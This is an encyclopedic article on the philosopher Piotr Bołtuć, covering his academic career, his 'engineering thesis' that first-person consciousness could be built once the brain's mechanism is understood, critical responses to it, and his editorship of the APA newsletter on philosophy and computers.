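# Piotr Bołtuć: career, editorial work and writings on machine consciousness

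## Education and university posts in Poland and the United States

Piotr Bołtuć, who publishes in English as Peter Boltuc, is a professor of philosophy at the University of Illinois Springfield (UIS). He has also held part-time posts at the Warsaw School of Economics (SGH) for many years. His main subject is machine consciousness, and his central claim is that if we knew how the brain generates first-person consciousness, we should be able to engineer it. He edited the American Philosophical Association's newsletter on philosophy and computers from 2007 to 2020, and has also written on ethics, online teaching and management.

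### Basic concepts

Machine consciousness is the study of whether and how an artificial system could be conscious, as well as the attempt to build such a system. In *Technology and Consciousness*, Rushby and Sanchez (2018) reported on eight workshops held in the summer of 2017 to assess whether machine consciousness is possible. The topics included the structure of the brain, theories of consciousness and explicit attempts to build conscious machines. White (2016), writing in the newsletter that Bołtuć edited, introduced Bołtuć's account of consciousness and then argued that studies of artificial systems are a necessary complement to studies of living ones, in part because research on living systems has its own limits.

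Much of the argument in this field is about what "conscious" means. Functional consciousness is defined by what a system can do, such as attend, report, plan and monitor itself. Suppose a robot sorts tomatoes by colour, flags the ones it is unsure about and slows down when its battery runs low. It has a little functional consciousness, and an engineer can test how much. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. The robot's sorting record does not show whether red looks like anything to the robot. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the name "hard problem" to the question of why experience accompanies physical processing at all. Bołtuć also distinguishes qualia from the awareness to which they appear. He calls that awareness first-person consciousness, or "h-consciousness" in his earlier papers.

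Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Reductive physicalists expect that a complete third-person description, of the kind a neuroscientist might one day give, would leave out nothing about consciousness. Non-reductive physicalists, including Bołtuć, agree that consciousness is physical but deny that third-person terms can fully describe it. This makes his claim about engineering sound odd at first, since he thinks we might build something that we cannot fully describe from the outside.

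### Warsaw, Princeton and Bowling Green

Bołtuć took an MA at Warsaw University in 1986 with a thesis on Plato. The thesis is titled "Plato's Later Metaphysics: Parmenides" in his *Curriculum Vitæ* (2023) and "Paradox of Openness in Plato's Metaphysics" on his personal website. He had already published an article on the *Parmenides*, the dialogue in which Plato criticizes his own theory of forms, in the journal *Studia Filozoficzne* in 1984. In 1986 Czytelnik also published a book of his poems, which won a prize for the best debut of the year.

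Bołtuć was an assistant professor of philosophy at Warsaw University's Center for Peace Studies from 1986 to 1991. He held a UNESCO fellowship in Paris in October 1986 and spent two months at St John's College, Oxford, on a Soros fellowship in the summer of 1988. According to the University of Illinois Springfield (2013), in 1990 he chaired a committee that advised Lech Wałęsa's first presidential campaign on culture.

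Bołtuć received his Warsaw doctorate in January 1991, with Janusz Kuczyński as his adviser. It dealt with the relation between subject and object, roughly the one who experiences and the thing experienced, in English-language philosophy after the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson. An older University of Illinois Springfield page, *Department Faculty*, lists the field of the degree as philosophical anthropology, the branch of philosophy that asks what a human being is.

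Bołtuć spent the rest of 1991 at Princeton as a Fulbright fellow, with the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen as his adviser, and gave a talk on subject and object to Princeton's graduate philosophy club. The Boltuc website dates the stay from January 2001 to January 2002, which is almost certainly an error of ten years. In his CV, Bołtuć dates the fellowship from January 1991 to January 1992, and the university's 2013 announcement also places his time at Princeton before his move to Springfield. By 2001, he was an assistant professor in Springfield and chaired a subcommittee on online education.

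Bołtuć earned his second doctorate at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, where he was speaking to the graduate philosophy club by 1993. He also taught business ethics there, and in 1995 he published a book review in *Economics and Philosophy* with Edward McClennen, who supervised dissertations in the department. Bołtuć finished his own dissertation in 1998, with the moral philosopher R. G. Frey as his adviser. It is a work of applied ethics about partiality, the extra weight that people give to the interests of those close to them.

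The dissertation's subject is clearer than its exact title. Bołtuć calls it "Morality and Partiality" in his CV and "Morality and Particularity" on his website. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography, *Professor Peter (Piotr) Boltuc*, also uses the second title and repeats the website's titles for his two Warsaw theses. Bowling Green State University's *PhD Dissertations and Placements* lists it as "Moral Partiality". The university, which granted the degree, and the CV, which is more recent than the website, both use "partiality", so "particularity" looks like a mistake. The difference matters because particularism is a separate doctrine in ethics, about whether morality has general principles at all. There is little reason to prefer either of the other two titles.

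Before he completed the degree, Bołtuć became a visiting assistant professor at St. Olaf College, a liberal arts college in Northfield, Minnesota. He held the post from 1996 to 1998 and taught courses on applied ethics and on "Ethics and a Good Life".

### Springfield

Bołtuć joined UIS as an assistant professor in 1998 and became an associate professor in 2004 and a full professor in 2012. His recorded work from the first several years is mostly in ethics, administration and online teaching. UIS launched its online courses the year he arrived, and he reports in his CV that he has taught at least one online class every semester since 1999.

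As chair of the philosophy department from 2003 to 2006, Bołtuć set up a bachelor's degree in philosophy that students could complete entirely online. The local weekly Illinois Times covered the launch with some surprise at the choice of subject. Bołtuć told the paper that one reason was demand from students in the military, who had put philosophy among the three degrees they most wanted. He also said that there were very few good jobs in philosophy and that "I have one of those few good jobs." The online section took at most 20 students. Ray Schroeder, who ran the university's office of technology-enhanced learning, said that online students had the same teachers, textbooks and assignments as those on campus, whereas many other colleges handed such courses to their extension offices.

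The undated *Illinois Times* article calls Bołtuć an associate professor, so the degree probably opened between 2004 and the end of his term as chair in 2006. The University of Illinois Springfield and Bołtuć both describe it as the first online philosophy BA in the United States, though both had an interest in saying so. The university was still taking applications for the campus and online versions in late 2026.

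Bołtuć also worked on the Community Outreach Partnership Center, a UIS project with funding from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. He joined its team in 1999, became director in 2003 and was principal investigator in 2004–2005, on a fund he puts at over $1.5 million. In 2004 the American Philosophical Association gave him a national award for service learning, which is teaching through work in the community. UIS gave him a faculty excellence award in 2011. In 2012–2013 he was vice-chair of the conference that joins the faculty senates of the three University of Illinois campuses, and he chaired its budget committee for several years.

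In May 2013 the University of Illinois Springfield named Bołtuć the Louise Hartman Schewe and Karl Schewe Professor in Liberal Arts and Sciences, a three-year endowed professorship. The dean, James Ermatinger, cited Bołtuć's work "in moral and political philosophy and machine consciousness across fields". This was a change in emphasis from his previous distinction, since it recognized the subjects of both his doctorates, or work that had grown out of them, together. The university lists Keith Miller as the previous holder. Bołtuć had taught as a guest in Miller's computer ethics class that spring.

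He travelled most during the three years of the professorship. From February to June 2014 he was a visiting professor at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, where he led a doctoral seminar on consciousness. He was then a visiting fellow at the Australian National University. In 2016 he visited a department of experimental psychology in Paris and held an Erskine Fellowship at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. He held the fellowship again in 2022, and taught a graduate seminar on AI consciousness during both visits to Canterbury.

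From September 2017 to September 2019, Bołtuć was principal investigator on a US Army Research Laboratory project, titled "Philosophy of Visual Processing" in the University of Illinois Springfield's *Peter Boltuc* profile. He lists only two main grants in his CV. The Army grant supported research in his specialty, while the housing department's grant paid for community work.

In 2019 he became associated faculty in computer science, in addition to his philosophy professorship. He already had some ties to the field. From 2018 he taught a course called Philosophy of AI under both a philosophy and a computer science number, and Pentti Haikonen, a Finnish researcher whose philosophy of machine consciousness Bołtuć has written about, was for a time an adjunct professor in the philosophy department. Wood, of the university's news service, reports that the course draws heavily on the cognitive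 scientist Ben Goertzel, a leading advocate of research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or systems that can handle the full range of tasks that people can. In July 2023 Bołtuć joined Goertzel and six others on the research team of Simuli.ai, an AGI start-up. He has also been affiliated since 2021 with the University of Illinois's Discovery Partners Institute, an appointment without assigned hours.

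### The Warsaw School of Economics

Bołtuć's second university post was at SGH, which first hired him part-time because of his work in Springfield. He did not move back to Poland or into economics. Sources give different titles for this same job. His CV lists it as "Visiting Professor of Online Learning", the Lifeboat biography has "Distance Learning", and the author's note to Boltuc (2013), *Non-Homogenous Moral Space*, has "Professor of online learning".

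It is uncertain when Bołtuć's title at SGH began. The CV gives the dates as "200 –2020", with a digit missing, so it began between 2000 and 2009. By October 2003 he was writing for *E-Mentor*, SGH's journal on online education, which published his article "Education Without Distance", and he lists SGH among the places where he taught business ethics up to 2004. From 2005 he ran a course called "Rationality and Moral Choice", in which UIS and SGH students worked together online, and it continued until 2020. None of this proves that he had the title by then, but a start around 2003 to 2005 fits best.

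In Warsaw in those years he mainly taught ethics, using online learning. He gave graduate lectures on international business ethics from 2008 to 2012 and wrote an online coursebook for the subject, which SGH published on its website in 2014 with European Union funding. For *E-Mentor* he wrote lighter pieces: an interview, an essay on game-based learning, and reviews of books on wikis, copyright and virtual games. In 2012–2013 he also represented SGH in the European division of the World Bank Institute.

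In 2020 his title changed to visiting associate professor of management theory, still part-time. SGH's *Katedra Teorii Zarządzania* (2023), a short history of the management theory department, lists him among its eleven teaching and research staff as "prof. SGH", a rank within the school that differs from the title of professor conferred by the Polish state. SGH describes his specialties as the digital economy, with attention to the development of AI, and the role of social capital in managing crises, including the pandemic. He taught the first of these subjects in "Digital Transformation" (2021), on how organisations change when they rebuild their work around digital technology, and "AI: Values and Strategies" (2022).

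Social capital is the trust, shared norms and networks that allow people to cooperate. Bołtuć had been giving talks on it since 2004 and was particularly interested in its "thin" form, which usually means trust among people who hardly know one another. He later applied the idea to the pandemic. His 2021 paper in Polish, "Emergent Social Capital", appeared in an SGH volume on economics before, during and after Covid. According to its subtitle, it is an attempt to explain why assessments of Poland's social capital during the pandemic were so ambivalent. A companion paper with Friederike Fisher, on what the management of Covid showed about the value of "vertical thin social capital", was in peer review when he wrote the CV.

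The 2023 paper, "Industry 5.0: Theoretical Limitations and Ethical Chances", came out in another SGH collection and is related to the courses on digital transformation. Industry 4.0 usually means production that runs on networked machines and data. Industry 5.0 is a newer and looser label for what should follow, and the European Commission uses it for industry that puts workers and the environment first. Bołtuć had spoken on the subject the year before at a conference in Guadalajara, in a talk called "Beyond Industry 4.0, but not too far", which the University of Illinois Springfield reported in its department news. He has since planned a book, and in the abstract on a University of Illinois Springfield list of AI research he writes that AI, as it turns into AGI, creates the conditions for "the real Industrial Revolution 5.0". The word "real" suggests that he thinks the label is premature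 for industry as it is now.

Bołtuć still appears to be a professor at Springfield. UIS listed him as one on its website in August 2026, and in September it listed the book project under both computer science and his home department of mathematical sciences and philosophy. The latest firm evidence for the SGH post is from 2023. Some sources on his posts are out of date. The CV that UIS still had online in April 2026 dates from March 2023. Bowling Green updated its list of graduates in April 2026 but still lists him as the Schewe Professor, a title that lapsed in 2016 and that UIS gave to Lan Dong in 2017.

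## From the philosophy of the subject to the engineering of consciousness

Bołtuć wrote about the subject of experience for more than twenty years before arguing that a machine could be one. His early work explains why he looks for consciousness in an unusual place.

### Subject and object

Bołtuć's CV lists a 1984 Polish article, "Ideas of the Complementary Philosophy", and a 1987 introduction to the same philosophy. In 1988 he wrote on the "reification of the subject", the habit of treating the one who experiences as one more thing. He still objects to this, as in a long 2019 chapter titled "Subject is no Object". His Warsaw dissertation extended the problem to English-language philosophy.

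Bołtuć's later papers show most clearly which two accounts he thinks complement each other. One starts with objects, as the sciences do, but however fully it describes bodies and brains, it never captures the fact that things appear to someone. The other starts with what appears to us. On this account, colours and sounds are certain, but the existence of anything behind them remains a hypothesis. In *Metacomputable* (2017), he holds that neither account translates fully into the other, and that a philosopher should switch between them like a person with a squint who can use only one eye at a time. He finds versions of the idea in Spinoza, Fichte, Husserl and Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He denies that it amounts to dualism, the view that mind and body are two substances, because he holds that the subject is not a substance but only one end of the relation between perceiver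 and perceived.

Bołtuć first applied this to a robot in *Qualia, Robots and Complementarity of Subject and Object* (1998), a paper for the World Congress of Philosophy in Boston. He was responding to a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn something new, and Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

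Bołtuć replied that this argument refutes only those physicalists who think that third-person language can express all knowledge. Other physicalists can say that everything is physical but that language does not capture all of it. He then compared Mary with a robot, V, which stores information about the physics of colour and has a working red-light detector that has never been exposed to red light. When V is shown a ripe tomato, it gains information that it lacked, as Mary does. An observer could not tell from their reactions which was human. If gaining new information were enough to refute physicalism, V's case would refute it too, and hardly anyone would want to say that about a robot.

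The comparison, which Bołtuć called the Turing Test for Perceptive Robots, works against Jackson's argument. Bołtuć accepted that it does not settle whether V has experiences. Mary's story is convincing because we expect red to look like something to her, and he did not expect that of V. To address this open question, he returned to the complementary view and found support in the work of the Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman, who argued that we can know everything objective about a person without knowing what it is like to be that person. Bołtuć cites the transparencies from a lecture that Harman gave at Princeton in October 1991, when Bołtuć was a Fulbright fellow there.

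### From robot V to h-consciousness

By 2007 Bołtuć was asking whether a machine could have what V lacked. In "Replication of the Hard Problem of Consciousness in AI and Bio-AI", he and Nicholas Boltuc argued that if we come to understand first-person consciousness in clear terms, we can write an algorithm for it and, in principle, use that algorithm to build it. They left open whether we will ever understand it that well, and whether it could be built from inorganic material. If it could be built only from organic material ("Bio-AI"), someone would have to explain how building such a machine differs from modifying an organism.

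Bołtuć set out his vocabulary more fully in a 2009 article in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. His CV calls it "The Philosophical Problem in Machine Consciousness", but the published title has "Issue" instead of "Problem", according to PhilArchive's *Results for 'machine consciousness'* and his own later references. He thought that robots already had some functional consciousness. "Phenomenal consciousness" is the usual philosophical term for experience, but some researchers had begun to use it for abilities that a robot can also have, such as recognizing colours, so Bołtuć needed the stricter term h-consciousness (the "h" stands for "hard"). A camera has a perspective because it takes pictures from somewhere, but nobody inside it is looking at them. He calls this the "Is anybody home?" problem.

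He gave the claim its present name in the title of a 2012 article, "The Engineering Thesis in Machine Consciousness". In the abstract on PhilArchive, he grants that others have made a persuasive case for engineering functional consciousness. He adds that h-consciousness should also be possible to engineer if non-reductive naturalism is true.

### The engineering thesis

Bołtuć sets out the thesis step by step in *Metacomputable*. With its assumptions made explicit, the argument is roughly this:

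1. People have first-person consciousness, and a natural process in the brain generates it.
2. Science can in principle explain natural processes, including this one.
3. To explain a process, in the strict sense, is to describe it mathematically.
4. Such a description also serves as a blueprint for producing the process.
5. So if science one day explains how brains generate first-person consciousness, engineers should be able to generate it too, by realizing the description in suitable matter.

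Bołtuć specifies "suitable matter" because, in his view, simulating how the brain generates consciousness would not produce consciousness, just as running the equations of a tsunami on a computer gets nothing wet. Engineers would have to "inlay" the mathematics in some physical substance that can carry out the process. He compares this to an artificial heart, which has to pump blood and not just model the pumping. He therefore disagrees with those who think the right program would be conscious on any computer that could run it.

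It is hard to see how a mathematical description could be enough for a non-reductive physicalist like Bołtuć. He answers by treating consciousness as a black box. Engineers need to know what generates it, and they can leave its ultimate nature to philosophers. This is reasonable up to a point, since people have often made things before they understood them. But it makes the second premise harder to satisfy, because neuroscientists would have to find out which brain process generates consciousness, rather than merely accompanying it, without a third-person description of consciousness itself.

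Bołtuć thinks that anyone who rejects the thesis must either deny first-person consciousness or put it beyond the reach of science. But one could also reject the third premise. Biologists explain a good deal without equations, and such explanations might not be precise enough to build from. The argument is also not specific to consciousness and would work equally well for digestion. Bołtuć would probably welcome that, because he regards consciousness as a natural function that we share with rats and frogs, and sees no need to treat it as the essence of a person. But because the argument is so general, it gives us no idea what the process is or how close anyone is to finding it.

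### The nurse's question

Bołtuć explains what he wants to engineer most plainly through a hospital example. *First-Person Consciousness as Hardware* (Boltuc, 2015) uses a nurse's report that a patient has regained consciousness after surgery as the standard case of first-person consciousness. The patient may have no memory yet and no advanced mental abilities, but she is "online", as he puts it, and there is something it is like to be her. He used the example again in an interview with the technology writer Daniel Faggella. In *The Case of the Conscious Machine* (Faggella, 2015), the nurse is interested only in whether the light is on, not in the patient's abilities or personality.

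In practice, a nurse finds out whether a patient is conscious by speaking to the patient and watching for a response. This evidence is functional, and she could wrongly conclude that a patient who was aware but unable to move was unconscious. But the example also supports Bołtuć's view, because we can make sense of her being wrong, which means she is asking about something other than the response.

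The example also shows why Bołtuć places the hard problem in the subject, whereas he reads Chalmers as placing it in qualia. Bołtuć argues that qualia are themselves objects of a sort, since they appear to someone. He points to studies in which neuroscientists used brain scans to reconstruct what people were watching. If a machine can make a film of what someone sees, he argues, the content of experience is not so private, and the hard part is explaining how there can be anyone to whom it appears.

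This is the least secure part of his case. A film reconstructed from brain activity shows what a person was looking at, but not that red looked to them the way it looks to us, which is what concerns people who worry about qualia. There is also the older objection, held by David Hume and more recently Derek Parfit, that there is no subject over and above the bundle of experiences. Bołtuć answers that Hume looked with only one of the two eyes. He assumes as little as possible about the subject, comparing it to a mirror that has to be there for anything to appear in it.

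The same picture is behind his claim that consciousness is more like hardware than software. Whatever carries the content of experience cannot itself be more content. A radio programme needs a carrier wave, and a visual scene needs light to carry it to the eye. Bołtuć distinguishes the content, the carrier wave, and the subject of the experience. He argues that a machine could produce the carrier wave. How the wave gives rise to a subject is less clear, and the radio analogy doesn't help explain it, because a radio carrier wave can exist without a listener.

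### Projectors and computability

*Metacomputable* grew out of an objection raised when Bołtuć lectured at the University of Canterbury in 2016. Some doctoral students suggested that the stream of consciousness is probably not computable, whereas engineers build machines from computable blueprints. A process is computable, in Alan Turing's sense, if a machine could work it out by following fixed rules step by step. Bołtuć credits the philosopher Diane Proudfoot with the clearest version of the objection, though he was not sure that she endorsed it.

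Bołtuć replied that a product need not share this property with its producer. He asks us to think of the brain as a projector and the stream of consciousness as something like the hologram it projects. The projector might be computable even if the hologram is not. He calls a process "metacomputable" if a computable process produces it, whether or not it is computable itself. If there is one more link in the chain, so that a computable machine builds a projector and the projector produces the stream, the stream is "meta-metacomputable". This gives him several ways to save the thesis:

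| If the brain, as a projector, is… | engineers could… | and the stream would be… |
|---|---|---|
| computable | build a projector that works the same way | metacomputable |
| non-computable, though a computable part or substitute would do the job | build only that part or substitute | metacomputable |
| non-computable, though a computer-controlled machine could build one | have the machine build it from the blueprint | meta-metacomputable |
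| beyond the reach of any computable process | perhaps still build one, by an argument he leaves to other work | neither |

"Excessive complexity" is one of the weaker reasons he considers for thinking that a brain is non-computable. Complexity makes a process hard to compute, but a process is non-computable only if no program could compute it, however long it ran.

His main example of a metacomputable process is a true randomizer. An engineer could design one on a computer and an industrial robot could build it, all by computable steps, yet no program could reproduce the endless random sequence it would generate. But the blueprint only specifies where the parts go, and the non-computable element, the randomness, would come from something like a quantum event inside the device.

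Bołtuć sees this, and calls the view that non-computable results always need a non-computable ingredient "computational dualism" and the view that computable processes can produce them unaided "computational monism". He leaves the choice open because he thinks nobody has settled it. But if a computable process is one a Turing machine could carry out in full, monism cannot be right, since anything such a machine produces is computable by definition. The randomizer works only if "computable" describes the instructions for building the device rather than everything the device then does.

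That is still enough to answer the students. A factory can follow computable instructions and produce a device that does non-computable things, so a non-computable stream of consciousness would not rule out engineering. However, the example doesn't support the stronger idea that computation alone could generate such a stream. If the stream is non-computable, the builders would have to find the right ingredient in nature, and the choice of material would matter even more.

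### White, Tani and Sloman

Jeff White and the roboticist Jun Tani responded to Bołtuć in three papers in the newsletter in 2016 and 2017. They first looked for a part of the brain that could serve as his projector, and considered the thalamus, which relays signals through the brain, and the reticular formation, which helps to keep us awake. For the sense that an experience is *mine*, they preferred the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that links perceptions with emotions. People with damage there choose short-term rewards and have trouble imagining their own futures. The region also contributes to empathy. White and Tani concluded that the "mineness" of experience depends on time and on other people, and proposed "most-consciousness" (for "mine other self temporal"), a richer notion than bare h-consciousness.

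White and Tani also changed the order of work. Bołtuć had advised studying brains first and building afterwards. They thought that brain research would always face the problem that other people's experience is private, whereas the builders of a robot can have complete information about what goes on inside it. They therefore looked for signs of a minimal self in Tani's robots. In the last paper they also distinguished simulated from formal consciousness and used this distinction to review the robot experiments.

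Bołtuć's patient is a problem for the richer notion because he would call her conscious even if she had no memory of the past hour and no thought of the future. If he is right about what the hard problem is, we also could not tell from complete records of a robot's internal states whether it is conscious. White and Tani acknowledge that their account does not solve the hard problem in Chalmers's original form. Their proposal is best read as an account of what a conscious agent like us needs in addition to Bołtuć's bare subject.

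Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, rejected the goal itself. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), he argues that the noun "consciousness" is too ill-defined to be useful in science or engineering. Most people agree both that sleep is a form of unconsciousness and that nobody can be frightened by a nightmare without being conscious. A sleepwalker who gets dressed and goes downstairs must see the stairs while asleep. Sloman thinks that technical terms such as "phenomenal consciousness" only move the confusion elsewhere. He wants researchers to explain the many things that different minds can do, including mental abilities that never show in behaviour, and says that nothing will then be left to explain.

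Bołtuć commented on the article in a four-page piece, *Sloman and h-consciousness*, in the same volume of the journal. Sloman answered him and the other commentators together in a response of some forty pages. Bołtuć thinks that something remains after we have explained every ability, and that each of us is certain of it in our own case. Sloman regards that certainty as trivial, because even a voltmeter that is wrong about the voltage cannot be wrong about what it measures the voltage to be.

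Sloman accepts that the adjective "conscious" is useful in ordinary conversation and in medicine, which is how the nurse uses it. The nurse example shows that the word has a clear everyday use, but not that it picks out a single thing for engineers to aim at. The nightmare and the sleepwalker are good reasons to doubt that it does, and Bołtuć would need to say whether the light of consciousness is on in each case.

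### What the thesis leaves open

The thesis depends on a condition that nobody has yet met. Faggella quotes Bołtuć as saying that we do not understand how the brain generates first-person consciousness, but that there is "good reason to believe" we will one day have the exact blueprint. The argument supports only the claim that such a blueprint is possible in principle.

The result might also not be a machine in the ordinary sense. Bołtuć allows that only organic matter may be able to carry the process, in which case the thesis could be true even if no silicon computer would ever be conscious. This would raise the question from the 2007 paper again, because something grown from living tissue to a brain's design might simply be a brain.

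Engineers would also need a way to tell whether a device they had built was conscious. Bołtuć treats this as a version of the problem of other minds. We do not doubt that other people are conscious, and in his view a device that follows a good blueprint would deserve similar trust. He also proposes an experiment, adapted from one of Chalmers's thought experiments. Suppose scientists have established that the thalamus generates first-person awareness. A surgeon replaces a patient's thalamus with an artificial one, researchers record her behaviour, reports and brain activity, and the surgeon then puts the original back. If nothing significant changes, and she remembers both periods as feeling the same, the artificial thalamus probably generates first-person awareness too.

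Reports and memories are functions, however, so an implant that sent the right signals to the rest of the brain could produce the same reports and memories without consciousness. Bołtuć partly addresses this by assuming that consciousness affects what the brain does, and by adding that the swap must not alter the memories. But the experiment was meant to find out whether a functional copy could lack consciousness. He acknowledges that measures of consciousness under anaesthesia, such as those of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, track its workings and its correlates in the brain but do not detect the subject directly. He also mentions a test that relies on conscious observers affecting quantum events, and says that physicists largely gave up that idea decades ago.

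Researchers who assess AI systems for consciousness in 2025 and 2026 often take a more modest approach. They draw up indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and check whether a system has them. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that consciousness involves broadcasting selected information to many parts of a system at once, so they look for a mechanism that does this. The more indicators a system has, the more seriously they take the possibility that it is conscious. They can use this method now, without a finished theory of the brain. But most of the indicators are functional, and researchers who use them usually assume that running the right computations could be enough for consciousness. Bołtuć rejects that assumption. He could accept a full set of indicators as evidence of functional consciousness and still ask whether the system had any subjective experience.

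### Later papers

Bołtuć returned to these questions in "AI Consciousness", written for a symposium at Stanford in March 2019, and in "Conscious AI at the Edge of Chaos" (2020). "Edge of chaos" is complexity theorists' term for the border between rigid order and disorder. In November 2020 he gave a talk called "Complementary Consciousness, for (and against) AI". Its title reused the label he had first used in 1984.

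In "Non-Reductive Physicalism for AGI" (2022), he recast first-person consciousness as creature consciousness, the philosophical term for the consciousness of a whole organism rather than of one of its thoughts or perceptions. The term suits the nurse's question, which is about the patient and not about any particular thought the patient is having. It is also a better label than "h-consciousness", which tied the idea to Chalmers's hard problem even though Bołtuć thinks Chalmers put the problem in the wrong place.

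## Editing the APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers

Bołtuć edited the *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers* from spring 2007 to spring 2020. The American Philosophical Association (APA), the main professional body for philosophers in the United States, published an issue on its website each spring and fall, alongside newsletters on feminism, teaching, Indigenous philosophy and other subjects. Despite the name, each issue consisted mostly of full-length articles. A staff member who introduced the new issues on the APA's blog, in *APA Newsletters, Spring 2017 Edition* (2017), wrote that the newsletters were often overlooked and shouldn't be.

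The call for papers in the fall 2017 issue of the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers* was open to anyone whose paper connected philosophy with computing. Bołtuć promised a review of every submission but had room for only a few. He did not hold authors to any one discipline's writing conventions because he wanted cognitive scientists and computer scientists to contribute as well as philosophers.

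The newsletter belonged to the APA's Committee on Philosophy and Computers, which Bołtuć joined in 2004. Committee members had priority for publication in it. Their official task was to collect and pass on information about how philosophers used computers in teaching, research and publishing, but they had long done much more, including running sessions at the association's three divisional meetings, writing position papers on open-access publishing and massive online courses, and choosing the winner of the Barwise Prize for work in philosophy and computing.

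Bołtuć put together his first issue in a hurry. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, helped by contributing "Searle on Brains as Computers", which Bołtuć thought another publication might have invited. The issue also had an article by Gilbert Harman, whose Princeton lecture Bołtuć had used in his paper on Mary and the robot. Ten years later, in the association's spring 2017 newsletter, Bołtuć thanked the interim dean of his college in Springfield for making his work as editor possible.

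### Rival views of the mind

Bołtuć often gave the most prominent place in the newsletter to people who disagreed with him. He opened the fall 2016 issue with "Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia" by Ron Chrisley and Aaron Sloman, six years after Sloman had rejected the whole project of building machine consciousness. Philosophers have often described qualia as private, intrinsic, known immediately and impossible to put into words. Chrisley and Sloman asked what follows if nothing has all these properties. Eliminativists conclude that there are no qualia, while revisionists conclude only that we were wrong about what qualia are.

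Chrisley and Sloman compare this to the difference between a hallucination, where there is nothing to see, and an illusion, where something is there but looks different from how it is. The comparison helps revisionists answer the familiar objection that if consciousness is a hallucination, someone must be having it, which seems to require consciousness. Revisionists can agree that someone is having experiences but say that she is wrong about what they are like.

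In Chrisley and Sloman's own theory, qualia are states of an information-processing system that can attend to the intermediate stages of its own perception. Such a system could discover that the scene seemed to shift because it had tapped its eyelid, not because anything had moved. A household robot might one day have qualia in this sense, though Chrisley and Sloman leave open whether present digital technology would be enough. The theory does not address Bołtuć's question about the subject of experience.

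In his editor's note, Bołtuć described the article as an attempt to find a position between naive realism about qualia and denying that they exist. He followed it with a philosophical cartoon by Riccardo Manzotti, who tries to close the gap between mind and body by treating the properties we perceive as relative. Bołtuć would have called this "relationism" instead of "relativism". He added that he was under the influence of Kevin O'Regan, who explains the feel of an experience by what we do when we perceive, and that O'Regan's explanation seemed simpler.

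Rapaport is even further from Bołtuć's position. In "Semantics as Syntax", the main article of the fall 2017 issue, he argued that a computer could understand language just by manipulating symbols. He was arguing against John Searle, who imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling characters. The man understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that syntax, the handling of symbols by their form, is not enough for semantics, or meaning.

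Rapaport defines syntax broadly as the properties of a set of objects and the relations among them. Semantics concerns the relations between two sets, the symbols and the things they stand for. But if a mind or a program represents both sets internally, the relations between them hold within one larger system, and so they are syntactic too. This conclusion depends largely on the broad definition. On Rapaport's account even the world has a syntax, so it is less surprising that meaning is syntactic, and Searle could still ask whether the program understands anything. Bołtuć introduced the article by noting its practical importance for self-driving machines and other autonomous systems, which need some ability to work out what is going on around them.

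He returned to the Chinese room in the fall 2018 issue. His note begins with two opposite lessons that people draw from the thought experiment. Rapaport takes it to show how semantics reduces to syntax. Lynne Rudder Baker, a philosopher who had often written for the newsletter, thought that real intentions need something more. As Don Berkich sets out her argument in the issue, agents must be able to form intentions, forming an intention requires an irreducible first-person perspective, and machines cannot have one. Berkich, a former student of Baker's, agreed that robots would need intentions, but he replaced the definition of intention she relied on with a more functional one from Donald Davidson, which does not require the first-person perspective.

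Bołtuć gave his own view here, remarking that Baker's first-person perspective, unlike first-person consciousness, requires self-consciousness. In his example, a patient waking from surgery is aware before she has any thought of herself, so she has first-person consciousness without Baker's first-person perspective. Baker's argument might therefore rule out machines that are agents in her sense without ruling out the machine Bołtuć wants to build.

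The same issue had an exchange between Rapaport and the logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord, which Bołtuć had planned to publish a year earlier. Bringsjord argued that computer science is part of mathematical logic and that Searle was right about semantics, because our understanding is closely connected to subjective experience. Rapaport replied partly by describing philosophy as a personal search for truth. Bołtuć thought this looked like "going for a draw" and told readers that Rapaport made a stronger case in the interview with Robin Hill that followed.

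### Philosophers and engineers

Rapaport had also written the main article for spring 2017, "What Is Computer Science?", his acceptance speech for the 2015 Barwise Prize. Some founders of computer science defined it as the study of computers, then added algorithms when critics brought them up. Donald Knuth defined it as the study of algorithms and then added computers. Rapaport pointed out that the two definitions cover the same things. He preferred to define the field by asking what can be computed and how. He then asked what can be computed efficiently, practically and physically, and what *should* be computed. Bołtuć recommended the article as an opening text for a course on almost any theoretical aspect of computing.

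The next article, Marcin Miłkowski's "Why Think That the Brain Is Not a Computer?", answers the main objections to computationalism, the view that brains are information-processing mechanisms. Bołtuć called the article provocative and Miłkowski a leading defender of a moderate version of the view. If Miłkowski is right, the brain might well be the computable projector that Bołtuć needs.

Bołtuć gave engineers a good deal of space in the newsletter. He ran Tani and White's series on robots over three consecutive issues, and classed its second part as science bordering on philosophy. In February 2018 he chaired an APA session on machine consciousness with two papers by philosophers, one of which he had written with Jack Copeland, and two by AI researchers, including Stephen Thaler, who later became known for trying to have an AI system recognised as an inventor.

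Kristen Zbikowski interviewed Thaler for the fall 2017 issue about his "imagination engines", which combine and transform images in a way that he likens to dreaming. In his note, Bołtuć reported that Thaler's ideas were already being used in product development, investment and the arts. But an inventor can explain a system in an interview without having his claims about it tested, and usefulness in those areas would not show that the system was conscious.

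The second half of the fall 2016 issue covered robot ethics. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor and the committee's new chair, argued that caring for those close to us is good for our own lives and characters, and that we could lose this benefit if we left too much of that care to robots. Sean Welsh tried to formalise hard moral choices, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Jordi Vallverdú and Max Talanov argued that a humanoid robot should age, because a being with no sense of limited time would not be much like us. Bołtuć suggested that someone might instead design a network that went on improving for millennia.

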